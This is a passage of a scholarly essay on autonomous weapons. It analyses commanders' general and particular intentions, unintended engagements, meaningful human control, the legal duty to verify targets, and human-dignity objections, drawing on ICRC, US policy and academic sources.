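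In another scenario, the software only advises. Whether an operator may rely on its advice depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other evidence supports it and how urgent the decision is. If the system rarely raises false alarms, intelligence reports support its advice and combat is under way, the operator may reasonably strike. If false alarms are common, the circumstances contradict the advice and there is no hurry, he should look for more information first.

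In the third scenario, which includes the search cases, the United States concedes that the commander "would not expressly intend to strike a specific target or target group". It argues that the attack may still be lawful, just as armies can lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to destroy a specific tank. In its view, the commander respects the rule of distinction by intending to attack whatever military objectives turn up, provided the weapon selects them reliably enough. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) put the same position to the Geneva experts as a draft conclusion.

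This concession limits the 2018 argument. If machines help because they carry out what commanders intend, it matters that the commander in this scenario intends only to destroy tanks of a certain kind and has no specific intention to destroy the one that the weapon destroys.

Armies have long relied on such intentions when laying mines. Anyone who accepts anti-tank mines cannot reject a searching weapon merely because nobody intended to hit that particular tank. But the comparison is weaker for a weapon that moves. A commander who mines a mountain pass knows where the mines are and which roads lead to them, whereas a weapon that searches fifty square kilometres will find vehicles in places he has never seen. The searching weapon could, though, check much more about a vehicle than its weight. The paper's other example, a system that shoots down incoming rockets, is easier to defend than either,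 because a rocket has nobody aboard, cannot surrender, and resembles hardly any civilian object.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) uses mines to make the opposite point. People who lay mines remove themselves from the decision about later attacks, because they do not know who or what will set the mines off, or when. The ICRC sees this as a primitive way of handing the decision to a machine. Both sides describe mines in much the same way, so the example cannot settle their dispute. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines does not settle it either, because campaigners objected mainly to the injuries the mines caused.

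### Particular and general intention

An angler who casts a line for trout has a general intention, to catch any fish that fits a description. If he lands any trout, he has done what he intended. A man fishing with a spear has a particular intention, to strike the one fish he has picked out. If he spears a different fish, he has missed, even if that fish is bigger.

The same explosion can fulfil a general intention but not a particular one. Suppose two tanks of the same model stand side by side and a weapon destroys the one on the left. The weapon has failed if a pilot had marked the one on the right because he thought a senior officer was inside, but it has succeeded if a commander had sent it to destroy any tank of that model. An intention can cover several objects and still be particular. An operator who orders a strike on the four tanks under the trees has decided which tanks he means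 before the attack begins.

When the pilot has chosen a vehicle, he intends to hit that one, and jamming would stop him if the software did not complete the approach. Better terminal guidance helps him do what he intends, and it makes the drone less likely to switch to another car, which would defeat his intention even if that car also belonged to the enemy.

The commander in the vehicle-search case has only a general intention. Better software helps carry it out by finding more of the right vehicles and fewer of the wrong ones, which is what the error rates discussed earlier measure. But however much the software improves, the commander cannot have an intention about a particular vehicle he has never heard of.

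The same is true in the person-search case, but the general intention is harder to turn into a target profile. The commander presumably means an enemy fighter who is still in the fight. The ICRC points out that this description is both very broad and very specific, and thinks it highly doubtful that anyone could program a weapon to recognise such a person.

General intentions are common in war. A captain who plans an ambush may order his platoon to shoot any enemy soldiers who come down a road, with no particular soldier in mind. When one comes, a rifleman sees him and decides to shoot him, so the captain's general intention leads to a particular intention further down the chain of command. In both search cases, no human forms an intention to attack the particular target.

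Defenders of these weapons can reply that gunners who shell a headquarters have no intention about each officer inside, and the attack may still be lawful. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the law requires a separate intention for every person killed. But the gunners do intend to hit that particular headquarters. Someone has picked it out and can ask whether it is a military objective and who else is nearby. A commander who sends a weapon to search a district has not picked out any of the things it will hit, and can ask these questions only about the district as a whole.

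### When the commander would not want the target hit

The Pentagon's 2012 directive, quoted in the United States' 2018 paper, defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages persons or objects that "human operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (an army's own orders about when its troops may fire). Accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces are the obvious examples. The directive's 2023 reissue, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, still aims to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The United States' *Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a later submission to the UN, claims that AI can make such engagements rarer, but gives no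 figures.

Under this definition, an engagement can be unintended even if the weapon does exactly what its engineers anticipated. Suppose that in the vehicle-search case a tank's crew has stopped, turned the gun away and hung a white sheet from the hatch. The tank still fits the target profile, so the weapon destroys it. The engagement is unintended because the commander wanted to destroy tanks that were still fighting and would have excluded this one if asked.

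The directive allows for this possibility. Its list of causes of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as software errors, jamming and decoys, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the policy appeared. American officials could therefore say that a weapon which ignores surrender is not fully reliable. This preserves their argument but makes reliability much harder to prove. Besides showing that the weapon can recognise a tank, testers would have to show that it can recognise a surrender, or that the commander will use it only where surrender is very unlikely.

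Suppose an armoured carrier takes soldiers to the front in the morning and brings the wounded back in the afternoon. Its shape, heat and speed are about the same on both trips. The law is less clear than in the case of surrender, because a carrier without a red cross may still be a military objective even though the wounded inside it are out of the fight. A pilot who saw medics loading stretchers might hold his fire without knowing whether the law required it. The ICRC values a person's freedom to spare a target that fits the profile, for ethical reasons that go beyond its legal status. A weapon programmed to fire at a match will fire. But a pilot who arrived after the medics had closed the doors might have no more information about who was inside than the weapon's sensors provide.

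It is unclear whether a strike on the carrier would be an unintended engagement. The commander may never have thought about vehicles full of wounded soldiers, in which case he had no intention to compare with the result. The definition also means that the more loosely a commander describes what he wants destroyed, the fewer strikes count as unintended. If he intends to destroy every military vehicle in a valley, then on a literal reading he intends to destroy this one. A commander who had excluded vehicles carrying wounded would have to report the same strike as an unintended engagement. A low count of unintended engagements could therefore reflect careless orders as well as good weapons.

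Circumstances can also change after launch. The 2018 American paper gives the example of a cease-fire negotiated after a commander has authorised an attack. The attack may then be unintended, even if it hits an authorised target. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their attacks within a period that fits the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or seek further instructions. A jammed weapon cannot receive news of a cease-fire, so a time limit set before launch may be the only thing that stops it.

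Delay affects particular intentions too. A cruise missile can take a long time to reach the building its crew chose, and a cease-fire may begin while it is in the air. In the chosen-vehicle case, the drone usually flies on its own for only a few seconds, so little is likely to change. A searching weapon may be active for hours, during which the situation of every vehicle in the area can change.

### Writing the exceptions down beforehand

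Devitt proposes that commanders think through such exceptions before they use the weapon and record the result in an "advance control directive", a set of instructions for the period when nobody can intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

The commander would first rehearse with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow down a rapid exchange of fire, or speed up a long, uneventful patrol, so he could follow the decisions at a human pace. He would then approve what the system may and may not do, and remain responsible for it. As with a patient's consent, his approval would mean little if others had given him partial or misleading information.

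A commander who had rehearsed the case of the carrier would at least have to decide what he wanted, and the directive would then contain an intention it had lacked. This would help less with the surrendering crew if the weapon's sensors could not tell a white sheet from a tarpaulin.

Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives do little to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. She replies that people can restrict a machine to tasks they are able to plan, and that the machine will keep following the agreement. But this consistency is a drawback when circumstances change. Doctors and relatives reading a patient's directive can ask what he would have wanted in a situation he did not foresee. In this respect the directive is more like the order to the lieutenant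 than a weapon's instructions, which a program applies as they stand.

### Responding to the commander's reasons

One way to judge a general intention is to ask how the weapon would behave if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their tracking condition on this test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Their tracing condition also requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

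The tracking condition draws on two theories. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise. Someone who stays indoors because of a phobia may fail this test, since he would stay indoors even if he saw a good reason to go out and help a neighbour. Robert Nozick held that a person knows something only if he would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine these ideas by requiring the system to register the morally important facts and act on people's reasons for caring about them.

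Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates the problem. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It was responding to the snow rather than to the difference between the animals, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

In the vehicle-search case, tracking would require at least that:

- the weapon would not strike if the vehicle were a tractor instead of a tank;
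- it would not strike if the tank's crew had surrendered;
- it would stop if the commander's reason for the attack disappeared, for example because of a cease-fire.

A weapon might destroy twenty enemy tanks in twenty attacks and still fail this test, because it would also have destroyed them if their crews had surrendered. The drone in the chosen-vehicle case also cannot respond to a white sheet after it loses the radio link, but its failure is much smaller because the pilot could respond to one until a few seconds before the strike.

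Unlike critics such as Peter Asaro, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a human decision shortly before each attack, which makes their condition easier to meet. People can also improve tracking by changing where a machine operates. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control on roads that keep cyclists out. Similarly, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender might meet the condition if its users sent it only against unmanned boats on the open sea. A general intention could then be enough, because either the weapon would recognise the exceptions or the setting would keep them from arising.

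The two philosophers doubt that existing military procedures guarantee this. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the tracing condition. In 2018 they also concluded that robots attacking without supervision in unpredictable surroundings would not be under meaningful human control, because the robots could not respond to enough of what mattered there. They leave open the possibility that better sensors and software could weaken that conclusion.

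The condition does not specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a weapon must respond to them. If only legal reasons count, the weapon must spare the crew with the white sheet, but perhaps not the carrier. If mercy also counts, the weapon must respond to more than the law requires. Tracking also does not make an attack good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both conditions, since the weapon does what he wants and he understands it. The American argument has the same limitation, so it depends on the premise that commanders intend to obey the law.

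### Limits on area, time and target type

The ICRC argued in 2018 that autonomy can weaken the link between what a person intends and what happens. The user of an ordinary weapon attacks a specific armoured vehicle at a specific place and time. With an autonomous weapon, he attacks armoured vehicles that fit a technical signature, somewhere within an area of several square kilometres, during the next few minutes or hours. The ICRC suggests that he does not apply his intent to each attack. Afterwards, people could explain that the weapon attacked because the target matched the signature, but they might be unable to give a moral reason for attacking those people in those circumstances. The link weakens as the area and the length of time increase. The ICRC thinks that targeting software that kept learning after its tests would effectively sever the link.

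A defender can reply that tight limits restore the link, and the ICRC partly agrees. It discusses limits on the area, duration, type of target and surroundings, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. American officials recommend many of the same measures. In its 2020 commentaries, the United States also expects commanders to consider which civilians will be in the area while the weapon is active and how many military objectives it is likely to encounter there.

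If a vehicle enters a stretch of road every two minutes on average, a weapon that searches the road for two hours may encounter about 60 vehicles that nobody had seen at launch. A weapon that searches for four minutes may encounter two. If the search is limited to one minute and one field, where scouts are watching a single tank, "any tank in that field during the next minute" refers to the same object as "that tank", unless another tank arrives. With limits this tight, the difference between a general and a particular intention almost disappears.

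Limits this tight would also remove most of the reason for using a searching weapon. An army wants such weapons because it does not know exactly where the enemy's vehicles are. If the commander knew the field and the minute, an operator could probably mark the tank and fire an ordinary guided missile. Looser limits make the weapon more useful, but the commander then knows less about what it will strike.

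A general intention therefore seems sufficient for some attacks but not others. It is enough for shooting down rockets, and probably for destroying tanks during a short period in empty country, where surrender and civilian traffic are unlikely. The person-search case is much harder to defend on these grounds. A four-minute limit makes it unlikely that a farmer will wander into the area, but a soldier can surrender in a few seconds.

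## Whether the machine makes a decision

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that a machine decides who dies. Defenders reply that people decide, and that the weapon only carries out their decision. Part of the disagreement is over the word "decide", which has at least three meanings.

In the weakest sense, something decides a matter if its output settles what happens, as a tossed coin decides which team kicks off. In a stronger sense, deciding means choosing between options by some criteria, as a chess program does when it scores thousands of positions and plays the highest-scoring move. In the strongest sense, deciding means judging that there are good enough reasons to do something, and being able to answer for that judgment. If a surgeon decides to operate, her colleagues can ask why, and she can defend her reasons or admit that they were bad. These three senses can be called settling,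 choosing and judging.

In the vehicle-search case, the weapon determines which vehicle it destroys, and that is all the official definitions of an autonomous weapon require. If the weapon compares and ranks several vehicles, it also chooses. It does not judge, at least with present software, because it cannot answer to anyone for what it has destroyed.

Defenders who say that the commander decides must be referring to his judgment that his forces may attack tanks of this type in this area, because he does not determine which tank the weapon hits. Critics who say that the machine decides are right if they mean only that it determines who dies, but the same is true of a landmine. If they mean that it judges who should die, they credit it with an ability it lacks. Their objection is stronger if they say that killing a person requires a judgment and that no human made one.

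### What people decide before the launch

People do much of the target selection long before anyone launches a weapon, as Ekelhof (2018) shows in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. Ekelhof, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, attended military targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. In her view, Western armed forces treat targeting as a planning process, which NATO divides into six phases, while the public debate treats it as something that happens on the battlefield. The process is controlled from the top, starting with the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, which approves broad sets of targets before the first phase begins. Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of the work.

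*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the same process as a repeated narrowing of candidates. If the Council has approved enemy ammunition supplies as a set of targets, for example, analysts may find a warehouse and compile a file on it. Other staff check how reliable the intelligence is, and the warehouse is reviewed to determine whether it is a lawful target. The commander then approves a list of targets in order of priority. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the building in front of them is the one on the list. When a target turns up during an operation, the staff go through the same questions in much less time.

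A weapon in flight has access to far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, so Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the last few steps of target selection. People will still define the category of target, build the target profile and set how closely an object must match it. He concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not automate all of target selection.

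In the warehouse example, people narrow the candidates down to one building. In the two search cases, they choose only a category, and the weapon selects a target within it. In the invented district with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles, people have adopted a rule meant to exclude the 400, but whether it excludes a particular tractor depends on the weapon's sensors and software. Nobody has chosen among the 20 military vehicles. People may therefore do most of the targeting work without anyone considering the vehicle that the weapon destroys. Ekelhof herself warns that autonomous technology could cause an unacceptable loss of control, although she thinks it could also increase control by helping people understand the situation better.

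The philosopher Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that a machine's apparent choices are really those of its makers and users. Similarly, a man whose will leaves his house to "my eldest grandchild living at my death" chooses his heir, even if he has no grandchildren yet. His solicitor has to find out who the heir is but does not choose her. Like the solicitor, a weapon that searches for tanks only identifies what fits a rule people have adopted.

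This comparison fits machine learning less well, because engineers who train software on thousands of pictures do not write the rule themselves and may be unable to state it. The software might take a tractor for a tank because of a pattern in the pictures that nobody noticed. The engineers were still involved, since they chose the pictures, tested the software and accepted its error rate. But it is more accurate to say that they were mistaken about what their rule was than to say that they chose to attack tractors or that the software judged tractors worth attacking.

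### What nobody has decided

Even if Robillard is right and the weapon is only a tool, no human has judged that the army may attack this particular person or vehicle. The man who wrote the will did not consider whether this particular grandchild, who might turn out to be rich or dishonest, ought to have his house. He chose her only by description. A commander with a general intention to destroy tanks of a certain type chooses his targets in the same way. Treating the weapon as a tool makes the gap more obvious, if anything, because if the weapon cannot judge and the commander does not know of the vehicle, nobody could have made the judgment.

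"A machine decided" and "no human decided" are different complaints, and either can be true without the other. When software proposes a target and an officer studies the evidence before approving it, the machine has chosen, but a human has also judged. When a lorry drives over a mine, no human has judged the lorry, but it would be a stretch to say that the mine chose it. The complaints also call for different remedies, because a machine that judged as well as a good officer would reassure people who doubt machines' competence but would not satisfy those who think a human owes the target a decision.

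Armies already make many attacks without a human judgment about the particular target, as a comparison with older weapons shows.

| Weapon and use | Has a person judged the particular thing struck? | What the weapon does after launch or laying |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank mine on a road | No | Reacts to weight |
| Shells fired at a located headquarters that nobody is watching | Yes, the headquarters | Falls where the gunners aimed |
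| Shells fired at a crossroads to catch passing traffic | No, only the crossroads | Falls where the gunners aimed |
| Missile fired at a radar that the crew has located | Yes, the radar | Homes in on the radar's signal |
| Harpy sent to search an area | No | Searches for radars and compares signals with a stored library |
| Drone in the chosen-vehicle case | Yes, the vehicle | Tracks the vehicle and steers towards it |

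The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari disagrees, because a mine typically reacts to whoever sets it off and makes no comparison. The ICRC bases its classification on what the weapon determines, while Sari bases his on whether it chooses. His distinction is less clear than it seems, since an anti-tank mine that does not detonate under a pedestrian also applies a criterion, though a crude one. The better distinction may be that the Harpy searches for targets, while a mine stays in place until they reach it.

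Artillery is harder to classify. Gunners often shell a place that nobody is watching. If scouts have located an enemy headquarters there, someone has judged that this headquarters is a target, even though it may have moved since. But if the gunners shell a crossroads at night to catch whatever is passing, nobody has judged that any of the vehicles they hit is a target. The gunners can fairly say that the crossroads is the target and the vehicles are incidental if they want to break up the road, but not if they hope to destroy vehicles.

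A homing missile fired at a particular radar uses its seeker only to hit that radar more reliably. If its users allow it to strike any radar of that type within a wide area, it becomes a searching weapon. The change could be small for the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn to recognise types of target. According to Sari, the operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target. The manufacturer says that the user's policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and that a later version might pick the second target automatically. Two raids using the same type of bomb could then differ in whether anyone had assessed what the bomb hit.

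A judgment about the target doesn't have to cover everyone who dies, since the pilot in the chosen-vehicle case may not know who is in the back. Critics can more reasonably demand a judgment about the particular thing under attack, which in the person-search case is a person.

Defenders can fairly point out that attacks were made without a human decision about each individual target long before modern autonomous weapons. Critics may answer that some of those older practices are also wrong, or that a searching weapon is worse because it extends them over a much larger area. But they cannot claim that every ordinary attack includes such a decision and that only autonomous weapons remove it.

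### The duty to verify a target

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, determine whether the law allows them to attack such a target, and confirm that what they are about to strike is what they assessed. He calls the last task individuation.

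1. The duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, not the category to which it belongs.
2. When someone activates a weapon that will select its own target, there is no particular target yet.
3. The user therefore cannot complete the duty at activation.
4. Someone or something must complete it later, and if no human intervenes, the weapon must do so.

Sari supports the first step by pointing out that someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is one. It might be an ice-cream van, his example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument. Norway's military manual requires the planners of an attack on a person to locate "the right person". In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, international judges similarly looked at who was targeted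 in each incident, and refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone they took place in.

For the Harpy, people complete the legal part of target verification before launch by determining that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon then gathers signals, checks how well they match and confirms the individual target. Sari considers this a modest share of the duty to verify, because the signal the Harpy detects is what defines its targets. A weapon with a camera has to rely on features such as shape, which only stand in for what makes an object a lawful target, so more of the verification depends on how well those substitutes work.

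The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since no human intervenes after activation, the user must assess every possible strike beforehand, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is easier for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, than for objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes it.

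Sari objects that the ICRC demands something impossible, because people cannot classify an object they do not know exists. If humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it wants to ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. Sari also sees a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC expects attackers to keep gathering and analysing information until an attack is launched and, where feasible, during it. If the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, as the ICRC holds, something must evaluate information after activation, and the Lieber Institute article concludes that this must be the weapon.

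The ICRC could reply that, in some attacks, checking a whole set of objects verifies each of its members. If scouts check every vehicle in a fenced depot and find that all of them are military, then someone has verified whichever one the weapon hits. But in that case people have already identified the objects that the weapon may attack, which makes this close to an attack on a chosen group. When the weapon is used over fifty square kilometres of farmland, the user can only predict that it will hit military vehicles. The ICRC could argue that the law requires only what is feasible, but even an excellent prediction does not verify the object that the weapon hits.

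Sari and the ICRC largely agree about the facts. When the user activates a searching weapon, no human has classified the object it will strike. The ICRC would restrict the weapon so tightly that the user can vouch for every possible strike, while Sari would let the weapon finish the verification. In his view, the law requires humans to verify the target when this is feasible and they would do it more reliably than the machine, but not when the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine is good enough. He adds that a weapon which holds its fire when a match is too uncertain follows the rule that attackers must treat doubtful cases as civilian. His argument gives critics less support than they might hope for because, on his reading, the duty to verify calls for accurate classification, which a machine can supply by choosing well, without judging anything.

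The claim that the machine makes no decision is harder to maintain for the rule of proportionality. Attackers cannot properly weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. Sari sees several ways round the problem, each with a drawback. The weapon could send its information to a human and wait, which would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but he accepts that current systems are not capable of this. Or it could call off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be harmed, but it would then often have to leave enemy tanks alone. Critics have a stronger case here, because comparing deaths with military gains looks much more like judging than matching a shape to a profile does.

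### What human control must secure

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who write on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, think that human control serves three purposes. It provides a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians. It ensures that a court can hold someone responsible if an attack breaks the law. It also ensures that moral agents, not artefacts, make decisions about people's lives. Better engineering could in principle make the human fail-safe unnecessary, although Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that this will happen soon. They point out that image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches, an error that no human would make. But no improvement in the software would meet their requirement that moral agents make the decisions.

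Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for an attack is a separate question from whether a person judged the target. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, there might be nobody it was fair to blame, because the programmers and the commander would not have controlled what it did and punishing a machine makes no sense. A state could close this gap by making commanders answer for everything their weapons do, but a commander would still not have judged the particular target. Conversely, a pilot might judge every target himself and escape punishment because the evidence is lost.

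Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea, which the Dutch government has supported, that human control at the planning stage is enough. They think it may work for known targets, but a weapon that searches for hours may encounter civilians nobody expected. They would normally require a person to choose each target, if necessary from options that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, such as letting a system that only shoots down incoming missiles select targets by itself while a person watched and could stop it. A person would still have to approve each target in attacks on people or occupied vehicles, even in a desert or on the high seas, partly to check whether anyone had surrendered.

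Amoroso and Tamburrini do not regard every choice by a weapon as a loss of control. If a crew fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the crew has decided to attack all of them. By contrast, the Brimstone, a British missile, can search for vehicles inside an area that its operator has marked out. They call this a borderline case but think that the weapon, not the operator, makes the targeting decision. An early version of the Brimstone worked only this way, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a modification that would let crews pick out targets with a laser.

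## What human dignity forbids, and whether a target profile treats a person as a thing

Many critics would object to a weapon that selects people by itself even if it never struck a civilian or overlooked a surrender. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives the usual reason, that respect for human dignity depends on the process that leads to a killing and not only on the result. If that is right, making the software more accurate does not remove the objection. But philosophers and lawyers use "dignity" in several senses, and the objection is more convincing in some senses than in others.

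### What dignity means

Immanuel Kant thought that people have dignity because they can recognise moral principles and act on them. He thought that a thing has a price, so something of equal value can replace it, but nothing can replace a person. Kant concluded that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. "Merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, but the driver has agreed to the trip and earns his living by it. A bank robber who forces the driver at gunpoint to take him somewhere treats him merely as a means.

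Soldiers who kill an enemy do not usually use him in this way, since they would be just as well off if he had not been there. Critics who borrow from Kant therefore tend to rely on a wider idea, that nobody may treat a person as a thing, whether a tool or an obstacle. Heyns wrote that "death by algorithm" treats people like "pests or objects, as a nuisance that must be gotten rid of". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes this line in a 2018 article on the ICRC's blog, where she gives her own views, not the organisation's.

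States have treated dignity as the foundation of human rights law since the Second World War. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 begins with the inherent dignity of every person, and the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights derives its rights from that dignity. Human Rights Watch also finds dignity in the Martens Clause, a provision of several treaties on the law of war. The clause protects civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers, by appeal to "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience. None of these texts contains a rule about how soldiers may select their targets, so a lawyer who appeals to dignity still has to explain what it requires.

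Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, traces dignity to rank. In Rome, *dignitas* was the honour due to an office or a noble family, and Waldron thinks modern societies try to give everyone the respect that nobles once received. Dignity in this sense is a status that other people must recognise, and they can violate it by humiliating someone, even if they do him no other harm.

People commonly say that concentration camp guards robbed their prisoners of dignity, and also that nobody can lose it. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) describes the usual explanation, which is that the guards could destroy a prisoner's self-respect and social standing but not his worth as a person. The treatment was so wrong because he still had that worth. A weapon cannot take away a person's worth either, so critics have to show that the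 people who use it fail to respect the worth of those it kills.

### The hijacked airliner

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, declared void a provision that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked airliner cannot escape or influence what is happening, and that by shooting them down the state would treat them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others. The state's duty to protect the people on the ground did not justify this.

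The judges rejected all the arguments from the government's side. They called it a "preposterous fiction" that by boarding, passengers consent to being shot down. They did not accept the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long he has left to live, and officials on the ground could rarely be certain of what was happening on board. They also rejected the claim that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because in their view anyone who argued that was already treating people as parts of a thing.

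The court took a different view of the hijackers. If nobody else were on board, shooting down the aircraft would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them responsible for what they had chosen to do, and only a person can be responsible. They could also save themselves at any time by turning away or landing. (The whole provision was void nevertheless, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.)

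Under the ruling, dignity forbids a killing even though it might save many lives. So an army does not answer an objection based on dignity just by showing that its weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. But the case was about a killing by humans, not machines. A minister would have given the order and a pilot would have fired, and their deliberation would not have made the killing acceptable.

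The court also limited its ruling to operations "outside of a state of war" and did not decide what the state might do against an attack meant to destroy it. The ruling could hardly apply unchanged to ordinary warfare, where the rule of proportionality allows some civilian deaths.

Enemy soldiers are more like the hijackers than the passengers, because they take part in the violence. The resemblance is weaker for a conscript who had no choice, or for a soldier asleep in his barracks. The court's remark that hijackers can save themselves may help critics of autonomous weapons more than its better-known phrase about objects. A soldier can normally save himself by surrendering. In the person-search case, a weapon that cannot recognise raised hands takes that chance away, and the person who sent it knew that it would.

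### Whose dignity is at stake

Heyns and Peter Asaro focus mainly on the person the weapon kills. Asaro argues that people deserve a valid reason before anyone takes their lives, and that an algorithm's calculation cannot replace the human review this requires.

The lawyer Dan Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, rejects this argument. He points out that combatants have never owed their enemies a reason, and that civilians who die in a proportionate attack seldom learn why. Asaro could reply that a good reason must exist, even if the victim never hears it. Saxon also argues that death and indignity are different. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, which is a separate war crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court counted burying corpses in latrine pits as such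 an outrage. In these cases the judges considered what had happened to the victim, not who or what had done it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judges were interpreting the definition of one crime. Murder comes under another heading, but that does not show that murderers respect their victims' dignity. Saxon himself mentions that the German constitutional court connects life and dignity much more closely, describing human life as the vital basis of dignity.

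Saxon thinks the real violation is of the dignity of the living. People develop judgement by using it, and he regards the capacity to reason about serious matters as part of what gives them dignity. Soldiers who leave such matters to machines lose the chance to exercise that capacity. As weapons become faster, soldiers will also have less time to notice that something has changed and step in. In his view, nobody may transfer these responsibilities to software, even if the resulting attacks are lawful.

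This account has the advantage of covering weapons that search for tanks as well as those that search for people, since the commander gives up the same kind of judgement in both cases. But a commander who thinks hard about where and when to use a searching weapon is still reasoning about a serious matter. Speed also puts pressure on officers who approve targets suggested by software, so that problem is not unique to autonomous weapons. And it seems odd to say that a killing is wrong mainly because the killer missed an opportunity to reflect.

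Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher whose objections Sharkey summarises, thinks civilians' dignity is most at risk. Soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though many conscripts could not, while civilians usually cannot leave. An unpredictable weapon circling above a town might frighten people so badly that their suffering resembles torture. Birnbacher accepts that this would violate their dignity. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, so the violation depends more on how an army uses a weapon than on who selects its targets.

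### The objectification argument

Most objections on behalf of the person targeted amount to a charge of objectification, which means treating a person merely as a thing.

1. A weapon that searches for people registers each of them only as sensor data that either match a target profile or do not.
2. To kill a person on that basis is to treat the person as a thing.
3. Dignity forbids treating a person as a thing.
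4. Dignity therefore forbids the use of such a weapon.

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn made an early version of this argument in 2013, writing that programming a robot to kill a human treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". They distinguished this from accidental deaths, which machines have always caused. A factory press that crushes a worker does not insult him, but on their view someone who programs a machine to kill him does.

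Maya Brehm's 2019 paper for Article 36 separates "targeting the wrong people" from "targeting people wrongly". If software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it targets the wrong person, and better software might avoid that mistake. But in Brehm's view, killing a fighter whom the law allows the weapon's users to attack could still wrong him. The users might be unable to explain intelligibly why he in particular became a target, or the target profile might have selected him partly by his sex or age. Brehm also warns about armies that clear an area of civilians so that a weapon can operate there safely. Anyone who stays may then have to prove that he is not a target, although the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

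Human Rights Watch calls the reduction of people to data "digital dehumanization". It argues, in part, that developers turn potential targets into data points long before an attack, when nobody's life is in immediate danger. As a result, it argues, nobody considers the value of the individual's life, either then or when the weapon finds that person.

Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that some of the worst killing in history has been cold and systematic. They are replying to defenders of autonomous weapons, who often point out that machines do not act out of rage or fear. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by body counts, and soldiers came to see anyone in the loose clothes they called "black pajamas" as a possible enemy. In the later American drone programme, according to an intelligence source, a person under surveillance was "just a 'selector' to an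 analyst". Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on massacres, Renic and Schwarz explain that people lose their inhibitions about violence when an authority approves it, when it becomes routine and when they stop seeing the victims as human. They expect autonomous weapons to encourage all of this, and to dehumanise the operators as well as the targets.

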